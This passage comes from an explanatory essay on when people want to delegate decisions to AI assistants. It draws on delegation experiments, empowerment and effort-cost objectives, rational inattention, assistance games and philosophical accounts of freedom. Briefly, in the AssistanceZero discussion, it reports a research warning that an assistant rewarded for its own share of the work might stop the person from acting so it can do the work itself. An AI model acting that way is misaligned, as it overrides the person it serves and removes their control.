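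The experiment leaves out the most common reason for delegating, which is to save work, because participants had to take the quiz however they bet. They also all wanted the same outcome, the $20. A comparable case in the kitchen is a person who has decided on curry and insists on cooking it themselves, even though they admit the robot's curry is slightly more likely to turn out well.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to decide using a task where participants chose a project whose result affected several people. Someone who values that right might enjoy having power over others as well as running their own affairs.

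Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, wanted a measure that excluded power over others and confidence in one's own skill. They recruited 1,422 people online, and each person chose ten times between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same while the top prize of the other changed, until a program could estimate the prize at which the person liked both equally. The program then offered that person, at various prices, the option to choose between two equally attractive lotteries or let someone else choose.

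Let $U_i$ be the value that person $i$ places on either lottery, $p$ the price of choosing personally, and $d_i$ the intrinsic value of deciding. The person's total value is

$$V_i = \begin{cases} U_i + d_i - p & \text{if they choose} \\ U_i & \text{if someone else chooses.} \end{cases}$$

$U_i$ is the same in both cases, so the person keeps the decision whenever $d_i$ is greater than $p$. The highest price they accept therefore measures $d_i$. If they would have to be paid to choose, $d_i$ is negative.

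On average, people would pay 5.0% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves. But while 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to avoid choosing, and 19.1% would pay for neither. For a lottery worth $20, those who wanted to choose would have paid about $2.80 on average, and those who wanted to avoid it about $1.80.

The result depends on the two lotteries being equally attractive, since otherwise a person might pay to choose because they preferred one of them. Freundt and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 49% of participants whose earlier choices were highly consistent. These participants' average premium was 5.6%, and the researchers estimate that any remaining benefit from picking the better lottery was worth less than 1%. A repeat of the experiment with university students in a laboratory gave similar results.

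The 27.1% would pay to avoid a free choice between two lotteries, even though having that choice adds one bit of empowerment. This is a problem for any assistant that assumes more control is always better. Avoiding the choice saved them little effort, because picking one of two lotteries takes a moment. Perhaps they didn't want to feel responsible for a bad draw. Freundt and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which some people paid to let a random device choose for them.

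A questionnaire about control wouldn't identify these people either. Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between their measure and standard psychological scales, including one for how much control people want and another for how much they feel they have. Someone who says they like to be in charge may still pay to be rid of a small decision.

Both experiments involved small sums and brief decisions. Freundt and colleagues warn that the intrinsic value of deciding may depend heavily on the context, so a designer can't assume that their 5% applies to choosing a doctor or a birthday card. Neither experiment included a long, tedious task, and a person who would pay $1 to choose dinner might pay much more to avoid cooking it.

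### Does it matter who takes over?

Freundt and colleagues ran another version in which the alternative to choosing was a coin toss instead of another person. The average premium fell by half, although 46.7% of participants would still pay something to choose. People in the main experiment therefore seem to have paid partly to keep another person from deciding for them. Freundt and colleagues didn't test an AI, so their results don't show how much people would pay to keep a decision from one.

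Experiments suggest that people delegate decisions more readily to an AI than to another human. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants were more willing to delegate to the AI, but they delegated to both agents less than would have maximised their earnings, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. Hüholt (2026) also found a preference for delegating to the AI in a moral decision, where one might expect people to want a human.

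Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that what looks like distrust of algorithms may often be a more general preference for making decisions oneself. Their comparison supports this, since people who disliked machines would have delegated more to the human than to the algorithm. But this preference may not explain all of the reluctance to delegate. People may also have doubted that the agents would keep performing as well as they had, or overrated their own ability. In the quiz experiment, overconfidence alone raised the share of bets that people placed on themselves.

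These results conflict with Wheeler and colleagues' survey, in which respondents gave human workers an average trust score of 3.41 on a five-point scale and AI agents 3.02. The conflict may come from the tasks. The laboratory participants in hiring and forecasting had evidence that the AI was good at the job, while the survey asked about everyday tasks, including emotional support, without giving any record of performance. People could also trust humans more in general but still prefer to have a machine decide for them, perhaps because they would feel less judged.

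People's willingness to delegate also depends on how the AI decides. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, by Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, summarises experiments on delegating lottery choices to algorithms. Most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payout. Clearly fewer delegated to one that used their earlier choices to predict what they would have chosen, while avoiding plainly bad options. People were also more inclined to abandon the second algorithm after it earned them nothing. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices didn't explain the difference.

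The second algorithm is a simple form of goal inference, so some people who would accept an assistant with a fixed rule may resist one that tries to learn their wishes. An average payout is easy to understand and, for money, fairly easy to agree with. A kitchen robot has no equally uncontroversial rule. It could always cook the cheapest or healthiest dish, but many people would not want either every night.

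The willingness to delegate in this experiment is compatible with the underuse that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found. Most people can delegate and, as a group, still do so less often than would earn the most money. If an agent is better at every decision, a group that delegates 70% of the time is still underusing it.

### Using a delegate without preferring one

In most of these experiments, people made their decision about delegation before the task began. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 participants decide again on every turn of a bargaining game. They played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Players earned a bonus based on how much value they gained.

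Everyone played three games, with a different form of help in each, all from the same AI model:

- An advisor recommends a move, and the player can change or ignore the recommendation.
- A coach comments on a move that the player has already drafted.
- A delegate makes the move, and the player can't veto it.

Players could ignore the AI and act alone on any turn. If they used the delegate, they gave up control of that move only. After the games, Zhu and colleagues asked the players which form of help they would choose if they played again.

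| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of proposals made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of accept-or-decline decisions made with it | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |

The remaining 21.4% would choose no AI. More than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, yet players used the delegate for nearly half of their proposals when they had it. Their survey answers may still be accurate, because the survey offered the advisor as an option, whereas players in a game with the delegate could only delegate or do everything themselves. The figures are consistent with a preference for advice over delegation, and for delegation over working without AI.

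People who chose the advisor often mentioned trust and control. One liked the help and added, "I also like that I still have full control." However, 71% of the players who asked the advisor for a proposal submitted it unchanged. They apparently valued having control even though they seldom used it to change anything.

Players were much more willing to use the AI to compose a proposal than to decide whether to accept one. Zhu and colleagues give two possible reasons. Players may have thought that proposals mattered more, or found it easy enough to answer yes or no without help. If the second reason is right, people hand over decisions that take a lot of thought and keep those that take little, which would partly explain why final approval is a popular form of control. Players also used the AI less for accept-or-decline decisions as the game went on, while their use of it for proposals stayed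 fairly steady.

Effort seems to have affected preferences as well. On a five-point scale, players who wanted some form of AI rated the game's mental effort at 3.39, compared with 2.71 for those who wanted none. Some players liked the delegate because it took control away from them, which an empowerment objective penalises. One of them wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

Zhu and colleagues argue that people lose money by preferring the advisor. They score each group by its gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and groups without AI averaged about 54% in an earlier experiment. Access to the delegate raised the score by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. But the delegate's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help.

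Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for a proposal, and the AI took about ten seconds to respond. That left players less time to consider the advisor's recommendation, while the delegate could simply act. The instructions didn't tell players that the AI was good at the game, so some may have kept control because they had no reason to expect better results from delegating.

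Players may not have been making a mistake when they overruled the AI. When they changed the advisor's proposals, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, evenly balanced swaps can signal fairness and build trust, which the score doesn't measure. If the delegate only maximised gains, a player who wanted to look fair saved effort by delegating but gave up a chance to do so.

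People sometimes delegate a decision to avoid something that comes with making it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants played games of trust and cooperation and could let an AI decide for them. They delegated more than 50% of decisions about whether to trust another player. They delegated least, 24% to 29% of the time, in a game where two players do best by cooperating but each risks being let down by the other.

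Only participants who decided for themselves had to write a justification. Those who delegated might also have hoped to avoid blame for a selfish choice. These delegation rates therefore reflect a wish to avoid explaining the decision as well as a wish to avoid making it. Outside the laboratory, a manager who lets an AI choose which of two employees gets a day off similarly avoids thinking about the choice and can tell the disappointed employee that the system decided.

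Together, the surveys and experiments suggest that many people want to keep a say even when they let an AI do most of the work, but will usually pay only a modest amount for it. A substantial minority would pay to have less of a say. Most of the behavioural evidence comes from games that lasted about an hour, in which nobody had to live with an agent's decisions for months. People might hand over more as they get used to an assistant, or take tasks back after a serious error.

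### Can people tell which arrangement suits them?

If people differ this much, an assistant could let each person choose how to delegate, but that works well only if they know which arrangement serves them best. The economists Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people know this for two ways of telling an AI what they want. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought to mention it.

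In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Later, they made 13 new choices themselves. One AI agent predicted the new choices from each person's earlier choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5.

The agent that saw past choices predicted correctly 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that read instructions. The gap is small, but two past choices were enough to match the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, the predictions were about as accurate as those based on past choices. Written instructions can therefore convey as much as past choices, so the gap came from how people described their preferences.

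Participants also had to choose which agent would act for them, knowing that its decisions could determine their bonus. The agent based on their past choices did better for about half of them, the agent based on their instructions did better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. People mostly picked the agent they believed was better, but they overestimated the difference between the two and were often wrong about which was better. They did not pick the better agent significantly more often than they would have by chance.

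Everyone in this experiment had to delegate, so it can't show how much they wanted to keep the decisions. It does show that people's free choice between assistants can be poor evidence of which one would act as they wish. The same is true of the choice to avoid an algorithm that learns from one's choices, as many people did in the experiments that Suraci and colleagues summarise. They may dislike being predicted, which is a reason to respect their choice, or they may wrongly expect the predictions to be bad.

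How much control written instructions give also depends on the model that receives them. Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results overall. But when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions.

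## How can effort be weighed against control?

Empowerment gives cooking a meal and ordering one the same score, although cooking takes an hour and ordering takes a few seconds. Adding a penalty for effort fixes this, but the result depends on whether the penalty covers *execution cost* (the time and effort of carrying out a task) or *deliberation cost* (the time and effort of deciding what to do).

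### Subtracting effort from empowerment

The simplest repair is to subtract execution cost from the person's score. Let $c(A)$ be the cost of an action and $\lambda$ the number of bits of control that one unit of effort is worth. Effort-adjusted empowerment is then

$$\max_{p(a)} \left[ I(A;S) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[c(A)] \right].$$

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose the kitchen has leftover soup, which costs the person nothing, and three other dishes that cost $c$ each. Every action has one certain result, so the maximum is

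$$\log_2\left(1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-\lambda c}\right).$$

A dish that takes no effort counts as one full option, and a dish that takes effort counts as a fraction of one. At $\lambda = 1$, a dish that takes one unit of effort counts as half an option. The table compares cooking, which takes 1 unit of effort, with giving the robot an order, which takes 0.1.

| Weight on effort ($\lambda$) | Cooking (bits) | Ordering (bits) |
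|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.64 |

If effort has any weight, a robot that takes orders gives the person more effort-adjusted control than cooking would. The objective therefore favours handing over the work as long as the person keeps the choice.

Communications engineers solve a similar problem when some signals take more power to send than others. They set a budget and look for the largest mutual information that stays within it, a quantity that *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space* (2025) defines as

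$$C(B) = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x p(x)\,b(x) \leq B.$$

Here $b(x)$ is the effort needed to send signal $x$, and $B$ is the effort budget. In the kitchen example, $\lambda$ corresponds to the extra control that a slightly larger budget would give.

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) apply this idea to empowerment. They measure the energy an agent uses, not how tired a person gets, and they also define empowerment per joule, which divides control by that energy. They warn that such ratios are sensitive to actions that use little or no energy. In the kitchen example, someone who eats the effortless soup on 99.9% of evenings, and otherwise cooks one of the other three dishes at random, has only 0.013 bits of control but gets 13 bits per unit of effort. The pattern that maximises the difference at $\lambda = 1$ gives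 1.92 bits of control but only 3.2 bits per unit. A robot that maximised the ratio would therefore favour patterns in which the person almost never cooks.

Waiting needs a penalty too. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) points out that an idle agent uses little energy but still uses time. A penalty for waiting could stop a robot from delaying dinner to keep the order open. But if the robot counts two new bits of control at every step, the penalty must exceed two bits per step before serving dinner scores better.

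Effort-adjusted empowerment still depends on which outcomes the designer counts. If these include whether a cooked dish is salty or mild, the person who cooks has six options that take effort instead of three. At $\lambda = 1$, cooking then scores 2 bits, slightly more than the 1.93 bits for ordering from a robot that always salts to the same recipe. Somebody also has to decide how many bits an hour of work is worth, and few people could decide this even for their own work.

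A more basic weakness is that another option always raises the score, however little anyone wants to think about it. If ordering costs 0.1, a menu of 100 dishes plus the free soup scores 6.6 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* contains a related formula that doesn't fix this. In that paper, Heitzig and Potham show that for a fully rational person, their measure of power is at least as large as

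$$\max_{p(a)} \left[ I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)\,H(S \mid A) \right].$$

This subtracts the uncertainty about what an action will do, so it penalises unreliable options but not tiring ones.

### Charging for thought

Rational inattention, a theory in economics, accounts for the effort of making decisions. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt summarise it in *Rational Inattention* (2021), the theory assumes that people can't process all the available information but can choose what to attend to. The economist Christopher Sims developed it to explain why people react slowly to new information. Matějka and McKay applied it to choosing from a list in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

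In their model, a person doesn't know how good each option is but can find out at a price. Before choosing, they decide how much to learn so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \lambda \, I(V; X),$$

where $V$ is the true value of the options, $X$ is what the person learns about them, and $\lambda$ is now the price of one bit of information. Mutual information counts as a benefit in empowerment, but here it is a cost. Someone who matches dinner to their mood every evening, with four equally likely moods, uses two bits of information about what they want and has to pay for both.

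If $p_i$ is how often the person picks option $i$ overall and $v_i$ is its true value, the best strategy picks it with probability

$$P_i = \frac{p_i \, 2^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j \, 2^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

As information takes more effort to get, the person's choice depends less on the true values and more on what they already believed.

Suppose curry is the right dish on 70% of evenings and soup on the other 30%, and the person has to think to work out which is right on a given evening. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. These numbers are again invented.

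| Price of one bit | Information used (bits) | Evenings with the right dish | Value after paying for thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 94% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.82 or more | 0 | 70% | 0.70 |

With a penalty of 0.5 on thinking, the person thinks a little but still picks curry on 56% of the evenings when soup would be better. Above about 0.82, the best policy is to have curry every night without thinking. Effort-adjusted empowerment can't produce this result, because it doesn't penalise deciding.

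A good assistant lowers the effort penalty at which people stop thinking. If it recommends one of the two dishes and is right 90% of the time, checking its advice stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds about 0.32 per bit of information. If there is no recommendation and the options look equally good beforehand, the person should think at least slightly however high the penalty is, since even a weak hint is better than picking blindly.

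The model also implies that long menus have limited appeal. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) notes that the best strategy may assign some options zero probability, so the person only considers a shorter list. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive person ignores a duplicate of an existing option, and such a duplicate adds nothing to empowerment either.

The number of bits is a crude measure of how hard a decision is. Matching one of 64 equally likely seats to a passenger's preference takes six bits, while choosing between two job offers takes at most one. If the model applies the same penalty to every bit, the seat counts as the harder choice.

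### What is a menu worth to someone who doesn't want to choose?

In the dinner example, a person who finds thinking too much effort takes the curry. They have no reason to object to the soup being available, because ignoring it takes no effort. Rational inattention can therefore explain why people stop choosing, but not why 27% of participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment would pay to avoid a choice between two lotteries they liked equally.

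Economists had studied the value of menus before rational inattention existed. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who picks a menu today and an item from it later, without yet knowing what they will want. Under certain conditions, the person ranks menus as if the value of menu $M$ were

$$V(M) = \sum_s U_s(M), \qquad U_s(M) = \max_{x \in M} U(x,s),$$

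where each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have. With the dinner figures, a menu of curry alone is worth 0.70 and a menu with both dishes is worth 1.00, so flexibility is worth 0.30. Unlike empowerment, this formula gives no credit for a dish that the person would never want.

Kreps's person learns their taste for free. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, let the person decide how hard to think about it:

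$$V(M) = \max_{\mu} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\max_{x \in M} u(x)\right] - c(\mu) \right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a way of thinking the decision over, which determines how well the person knows their own taste $u$ when they choose, and $c(\mu)$ is the effort it takes. One option is to measure that effort per bit of information, as in rational inattention. At 0.5 per bit, the extra dish adds only 0.02 to the value of the menu instead of 0.30, and above 0.82 per bit it adds nothing.

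Ergin and Sarver's central condition is that people prefer to learn which menu they will face before they start thinking about what to choose. A kitchen robot could apply this by checking the fridge before asking whether the person would like curry or soup. If it asks first and then finds that there are no onions, the person has thought about the choice for nothing.

A larger menu is still never worse in either model. To represent someone who would rather have fewer options, a designer has to add a penalty for having the decision at all, perhaps because the decision brings responsibility for a bad result.

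### Scoring finished work by the effort it took

Ellis and colleagues approach effort from the other end, starting with the finished product. Their discounted pass rate gives an incorrect program a score of zero. A correct program scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 R + 0.5 W},$$

where $R$ is the number of tokens the person read and $W$ the number they wrote. They chose these constants to reflect that writing code is often harder than checking it, and to keep the score of a long but correct program from approaching zero. They used the measure to evaluate assistants, not to train them.

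For a 400-token program, the formula gives a correct result a score of 0.961 if the assistant writes it and the person reads it all, and 0.819 if the person writes it alone. Full delegation therefore scores higher on average whenever the assistant's success rate is more than about 85% of the person's. For example, if the person succeeds 80% of the time, the assistant needs to succeed at least 68% of the time. If they write half each and the person reads the assistant's half, a correct program scores 0.887, so sharing scores higher on average than full delegation only if it makes a correct program at least 8% more likely in relative terms.

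The threshold depends heavily on the constants. If the base were 0.99 instead of 0.999, the assistant would need only 20% of the person's success rate. The threshold also depends on length. With the original constants and a program of 2,000 tokens, the assistant needs about 45%. A lower threshold for long programs makes some sense because they take a lot of work to write, but mistakes in them may also do more damage.

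A correct program that nobody reads scores 1, so reading all 400 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 4% in relative terms. All failures score zero, whether the person noticed the mistake after a minute or the program deleted their files. The score has no term for control, so even someone who enjoys programming loses points for every token they write. The score suits short exercises with automatic tests, where the person wants a working program and little else.

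### How assistance games price human actions

Assistance games can in principle include the human's effort in the assistant's objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the assistant shares the human's own reward, which can include a penalty for chopping onions if the human hates doing it.

The reward in *AssistanceZero* has no such penalty. A person and an assistant build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, no matter who does it. Effort affects the reward only through the time it takes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a block placed ten steps later is worth about 40% less, so the assistant earns more by working alongside the person than by watching.

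Builders still did less work with the assistant. A simulated builder made 179 placements and removals with it and 245 alone, and completed slightly more of the house (92.6% against 90.0%). Sixteen human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. But nothing in the reward would make the assistant do more for a tired builder, or leave the roof to someone who wanted to build it.

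With an earlier training method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, so the researchers tried rewarding it for its own share of the work. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. Penalising human actions carries a similar risk if the reward includes nothing the person values about taking part.

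Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, set out a fuller account of costs. They judge a household robot against what would have happened without it:

$$\text{benefit} = \Delta V - \Delta C$$

$\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals achieved, and $\Delta C$ is the change in the cost of the actions taken. The cost of a human action can depend on physical effort, enjoyment, boredom, fatigue and the trouble of dealing with the robot.

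Some human actions should then carry a smaller penalty than doing nothing. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* gives the example of a delivery driver who likes driving on the freeway and dislikes residential streets. A helpful robot would assign freeway driving a smaller penalty than sitting idle and residential driving a larger one, so it would take over the residential deliveries and leave the others to the driver. A flat penalty per action would not distinguish between the two kinds of driving.

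In their experiments, Patel and Chernova default to assigning nearly the same effort to every action. Their simulated robots moved objects around a house, unasked, before the resident needed them. In one version, a language model played the resident and could accept each move, undo it or put the object somewhere else. Their method saved a net 17.7% of the resident's actions. With an earlier method, STREAK, the resident had to take about 2.6 times as many actions as with no robot.

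With a simpler simulated resident that never deliberately undid the robot's moves, STREAK saved a net 20.3% of actions, though it also disrupted 48.3% of them. An assistant's effect on effort therefore depends on how people respond to it, and real residents might respond differently from simulated ones. A robot that acts without being asked saves people from giving orders, but if it guesses badly, they spend time correcting its mistakes.

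### A rule for keeping or handing over a decision

The ideas so far can be combined in a rule for a single decision. Let $h$ be the chance that the person chooses rightly and $q$ the chance that the assistant does. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong choice, $c$ the cost of deliberating, and $\alpha$ the intrinsic value of deciding. With everything in dollars, the person should keep the decision if

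$$(h - q)L + \alpha > c.$$

The left side is what the person gains by deciding, and the right side is the effort it takes. A negative $\alpha$ represents people who would rather not have the decision at all, whom the menu models leave out.

The figures below are invented. They describe a routine choice (tonight's dinner) and a serious one (which flat to rent for a year). The choice of flat is shown with two different assistants.

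| | Dinner | Flat, weaker assistant | Flat, stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is right ($h$) | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Assistant is right ($q$) | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| Loss from a wrong choice ($L$) | $5 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Intrinsic value of deciding ($\alpha$) | $0.25 | $100 | $100 |
| Gain from deciding, $(h-q)L + \alpha$ | $0.50 | $850 | −$150 |
| Cost of deliberating ($c$) | $1 | $300 | $300 |
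| Result | Hand over | Keep | Hand over |

The person is better than the assistant at choosing dinner but should still hand it over, because the improvement isn't worth the effort of choosing. They should choose the flat themselves if the assistant is worse at it. If the assistant is better, they should hand the choice over unless they value making it themselves at more than $550. High stakes magnify any difference in accuracy, including one in the assistant's favour, so they aren't in themselves a reason to keep a decision.

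$c$ should include only the effort saved by handing over the *decision*, but it is easy to include more. Suppose someone enjoys choosing dinner enough that $\alpha$ is $2. Deciding gains them $2.25 and costs $1, so they should keep the choice. If a designer adds $15 to $c$ for the hour of cooking, the rule would have the robot take over the menu as well, even though the person could hand over the cooking and still choose the dish.

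The rule also assumes that the person either decides or doesn't. They could let the robot propose a dish and glance at the proposal before the robot starts cooking. Suppose checking costs $0.10 and catches 80% of the robot's mistakes. The expected loss, including the cost of checking, is then $0.20, compared with $0.50 if they hand over the decision completely. If they decide alone, it is $1.00, after subtracting the $0.25 that deciding is worth to them. This may be why many people in surveys wanted an AI to do most of the work but leave them the final say. The advantage disappears if they approve proposals without reading them, and rational inattention predicts that they will do so more often as the robot gets better.

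Treating decisions one at a time ignores how delegating one decision affects later ones. A person who never chooses a flat or plans a meal may get worse at it, which lowers $h$. The rule would then favour delegation more, partly because the person had delegated before. "Right" is also hard to define when a decision depends on taste, or when the person finds out what they want by going through the choice.

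### What would an assistant have to learn?

To use the rule, an assistant needs estimates of all five quantities, and people can't readily supply them. The assistant can estimate some of them from behaviour, such as $q$ from how often people correct it and $c$ partly from how long they spend deciding. It can't learn $L$ for rare, serious mistakes by waiting for them to happen, so it needs general knowledge about how much harm a bad flat or a deleted file can do.

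The effort of thinking is harder to observe. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) develops a method for estimating it from people's choices. But in Matějka and McKay's formula, choices depend on the value of the options divided by the effort required per unit of information, so a person who picks dinner almost at random may not care what they eat, or may care a great deal but be too tired to think. Either person might be happy to hand over the decision, but only the tired one would mind if the assistant chose badly.

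If a person takes a decision back and then makes the same choice the assistant would have made, the assistant could infer that they value deciding for its own sake. For example, someone who regularly cancels the robot's curry order and then orders curry probably isn't trying to get a better dinner. This is only a suggestion, and the person might also be checking that the robot still obeys. Freundt and colleagues' results suggest that a questionnaire would not reveal the value people place on deciding for its own sake.

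An assistant that learns from corrections can also ask people fewer questions. Patel and Chernova's robot estimates how acceptable a move is from how often the resident builds on it instead of undoing it. After a rejection, it avoids repeating the move for a while that day. It learns from rejected moves as well as accepted ones. When the researchers trained STREAK only on the resident's own actions and accepted moves, the net share of actions it saved with the simpler simulated resident fell by 14.3 percentage points.

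A resident's silence is weaker evidence of what they want than a correction is. If they would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort of putting a bowl back, they will tolerate any mistake that bothers them less than that, and the robot may count it as a success. They may also not have noticed the mistake. An assistant that relies on corrections should therefore make its actions easy to see and correct.

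Another option is to make existing choices easier. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds that a designer can improve people's welfare without estimating their preferences, by giving more exposure to what they already tend to choose. A kitchen robot could list a person's usual dishes first. But Engh also finds that when options are hard to identify, people lean towards whatever is common. Someone may then order curry because it is at the top of the list, and the robot may take this as a reason to keep it there.

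Sometimes the assistant will have to ask. A question should be worth more than the trouble it causes the person. Let $r$ be the cost of answering it, $p$ the chance that the present arrangement doesn't suit the person, $w$ the loss each time it doesn't, and $n$ the number of future occasions that the answer would settle. If the person can answer accurately, the assistant should ask when

$$n \, p \, w > r.$$

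Suppose the effort of answering a question is as bad for a person as losing $0.50. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance they dislike having the robot choose dinner, in which case each dinner it chooses is as bad as losing $0.20. For one dinner, asking is worth $0.06, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the answer settles the next 100 dinners, asking is worth $6. The robot should then ask once, "Would you like me to choose dinner from now on?", and ask again only if it has reason to think the answer has changed.

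## Is a person who hands over a decision less free?

Someone who lets a kitchen robot choose dinner from now on gives up very little. Suppose they also write down their financial priorities once and tell an assistant to run their finances without consulting them. Their priorities are to clear the mortgage before retiring, keep six months' wages in cash and never invest in tobacco. The assistant then pays the bills and chooses the investments, probably better than they would. Philosophers disagree about whether this person is now less free. If the person is no less free, an assistant that maximises human control may be protecting the wrong thing.

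### Control and effective power

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worked on this question for decades, from *Liberty as Control* (1982) to *The Idea of Justice* (2009). In the later book he distinguishes direct control, where a person brings about a result through their own actions, from effective power, where the person's preferences determine the result even if someone else acts. An attorney or a doctor can give a person effective power. If a doctor gives an unconscious accident victim the treatment they would have wanted, the patient has no direct control, but Sen holds that the doctor has affirmed the patient's freedom.

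Doing what a person would have chosen can differ from doing what is good for them. Sen's doctor knows that a patient rejects medicines developed through cruel animal experiments, and she may respect that even though she thinks such a medicine would help. Similarly, an assistant that bought tobacco shares for their returns might make the client richer but would override the client's preference.

Empowerment measures direct control, and it can fall while effective power rises. Suppose the client has spare money every three months and can put it towards the mortgage, shares, cash or a holiday. With full information, they would pick each equally often, depending on prices and interest rates. When they manage the money alone, they can choose any of the four, but they follow the markets badly and make the fully informed choice only 70% of the time. The assistant applies the written priorities and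 matches that choice 95% of the time. In both cases, the errors are spread evenly across the other three uses.

| | Client manages the money | Assistant manages the money |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the client's actions carry about the result | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Information that the client's informed preference carries about the result | 0.64 bits | 1.63 bits |

An assistant that maximised empowerment each quarter would hand the job back to the client, who would then get what they want less often.

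The zero in the table depends on when one measures empowerment. On the day the client writes the priorities, different instructions would lead to different investments for years, so the client's empowerment over a long horizon is high. It drops to zero only afterwards, when nothing the client does affects the investments.

The figures in the second row can't show by themselves that the client has effective power. An assistant that went by postcode might match the client's wishes just as closely if the neighbours happened to share the client's priorities, but the investments wouldn't change if the client changed their mind. Sen likewise distinguishes effective power from luck. A believer whose religion happens to be the one the state enforces gets what they want, but the state doesn't enforce it because they want it. Sen still thinks that being able to live as one prefers is a freedom of some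 importance, since a heretic in the same country is much worse off.

### When does a preference count as being in charge?

In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) agrees with Sen that freedom doesn't require a person to do the choosing. Pettit's more exact requirement is that the person's preference be decisive, meaning that they get the result because they prefer it and would have got something else if they had preferred that.

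Pettit describes several arrangements that can make a person's preference decisive. A delegate may follow the person's current or earlier instructions, or may guess what the person prefers, under threat of dismissal for guessing wrong. Or the person may leave an arrangement alone only because it delivers what they want, and would change it if it stopped doing so. Pettit calls this last kind virtual control.

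A client who has asked not to be consulted can still have virtual control. If they skim a yearly statement and would step in if something looked wrong, their preferences still govern how their money is managed, even if they go twenty years without intervening. But they have to be able to notice a problem. If they have also asked not to receive statements, they may never learn that they have a reason to dismiss the assistant, even if they keep the right to do so.

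Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment doesn't count virtual control, which is the ability to step in even if one never does. A client who is satisfied every year and never steps in therefore has zero bits of effective empowerment, as does a diner who always says "you choose".

Some people share a weaker form of virtual control with others. Sen's example is the police, who serve a citizen's liberty by preventing street crime although the citizen doesn't direct them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that such cases may show only that people happen to get what they want. Pettit replies that the citizen's preference does count, provided that citizens generally share it and the police would have to change their ways if they ignored it. An assistant with millions of customers may work similarly. A client with ordinary wishes benefits because the company fears losing customers like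 them, but the company has little reason to worry about the one client who wants to keep everything in cash.

### Do unused options matter?

The client might reply that they don't care about investments they would never have picked. Standard consumer theory supports this reply. Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that the theory treats a person as equally well off if they lose every option except the one they would have chosen. On this view, an assistant that locked the client's savings into their favourite fund would leave them no worse off.

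Sen objects that the argument conflates how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to their well-being, and how much it should matter when judging an action or a society. The lock reduces the client's freedom whether or not it makes their life worse. Two people's freedom can also differ when the outcome is the same. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, mentions Sen's contrast between a rich person who is fasting and a poor person who is starving and who, unlike the rich person, could not eat if they chose to.

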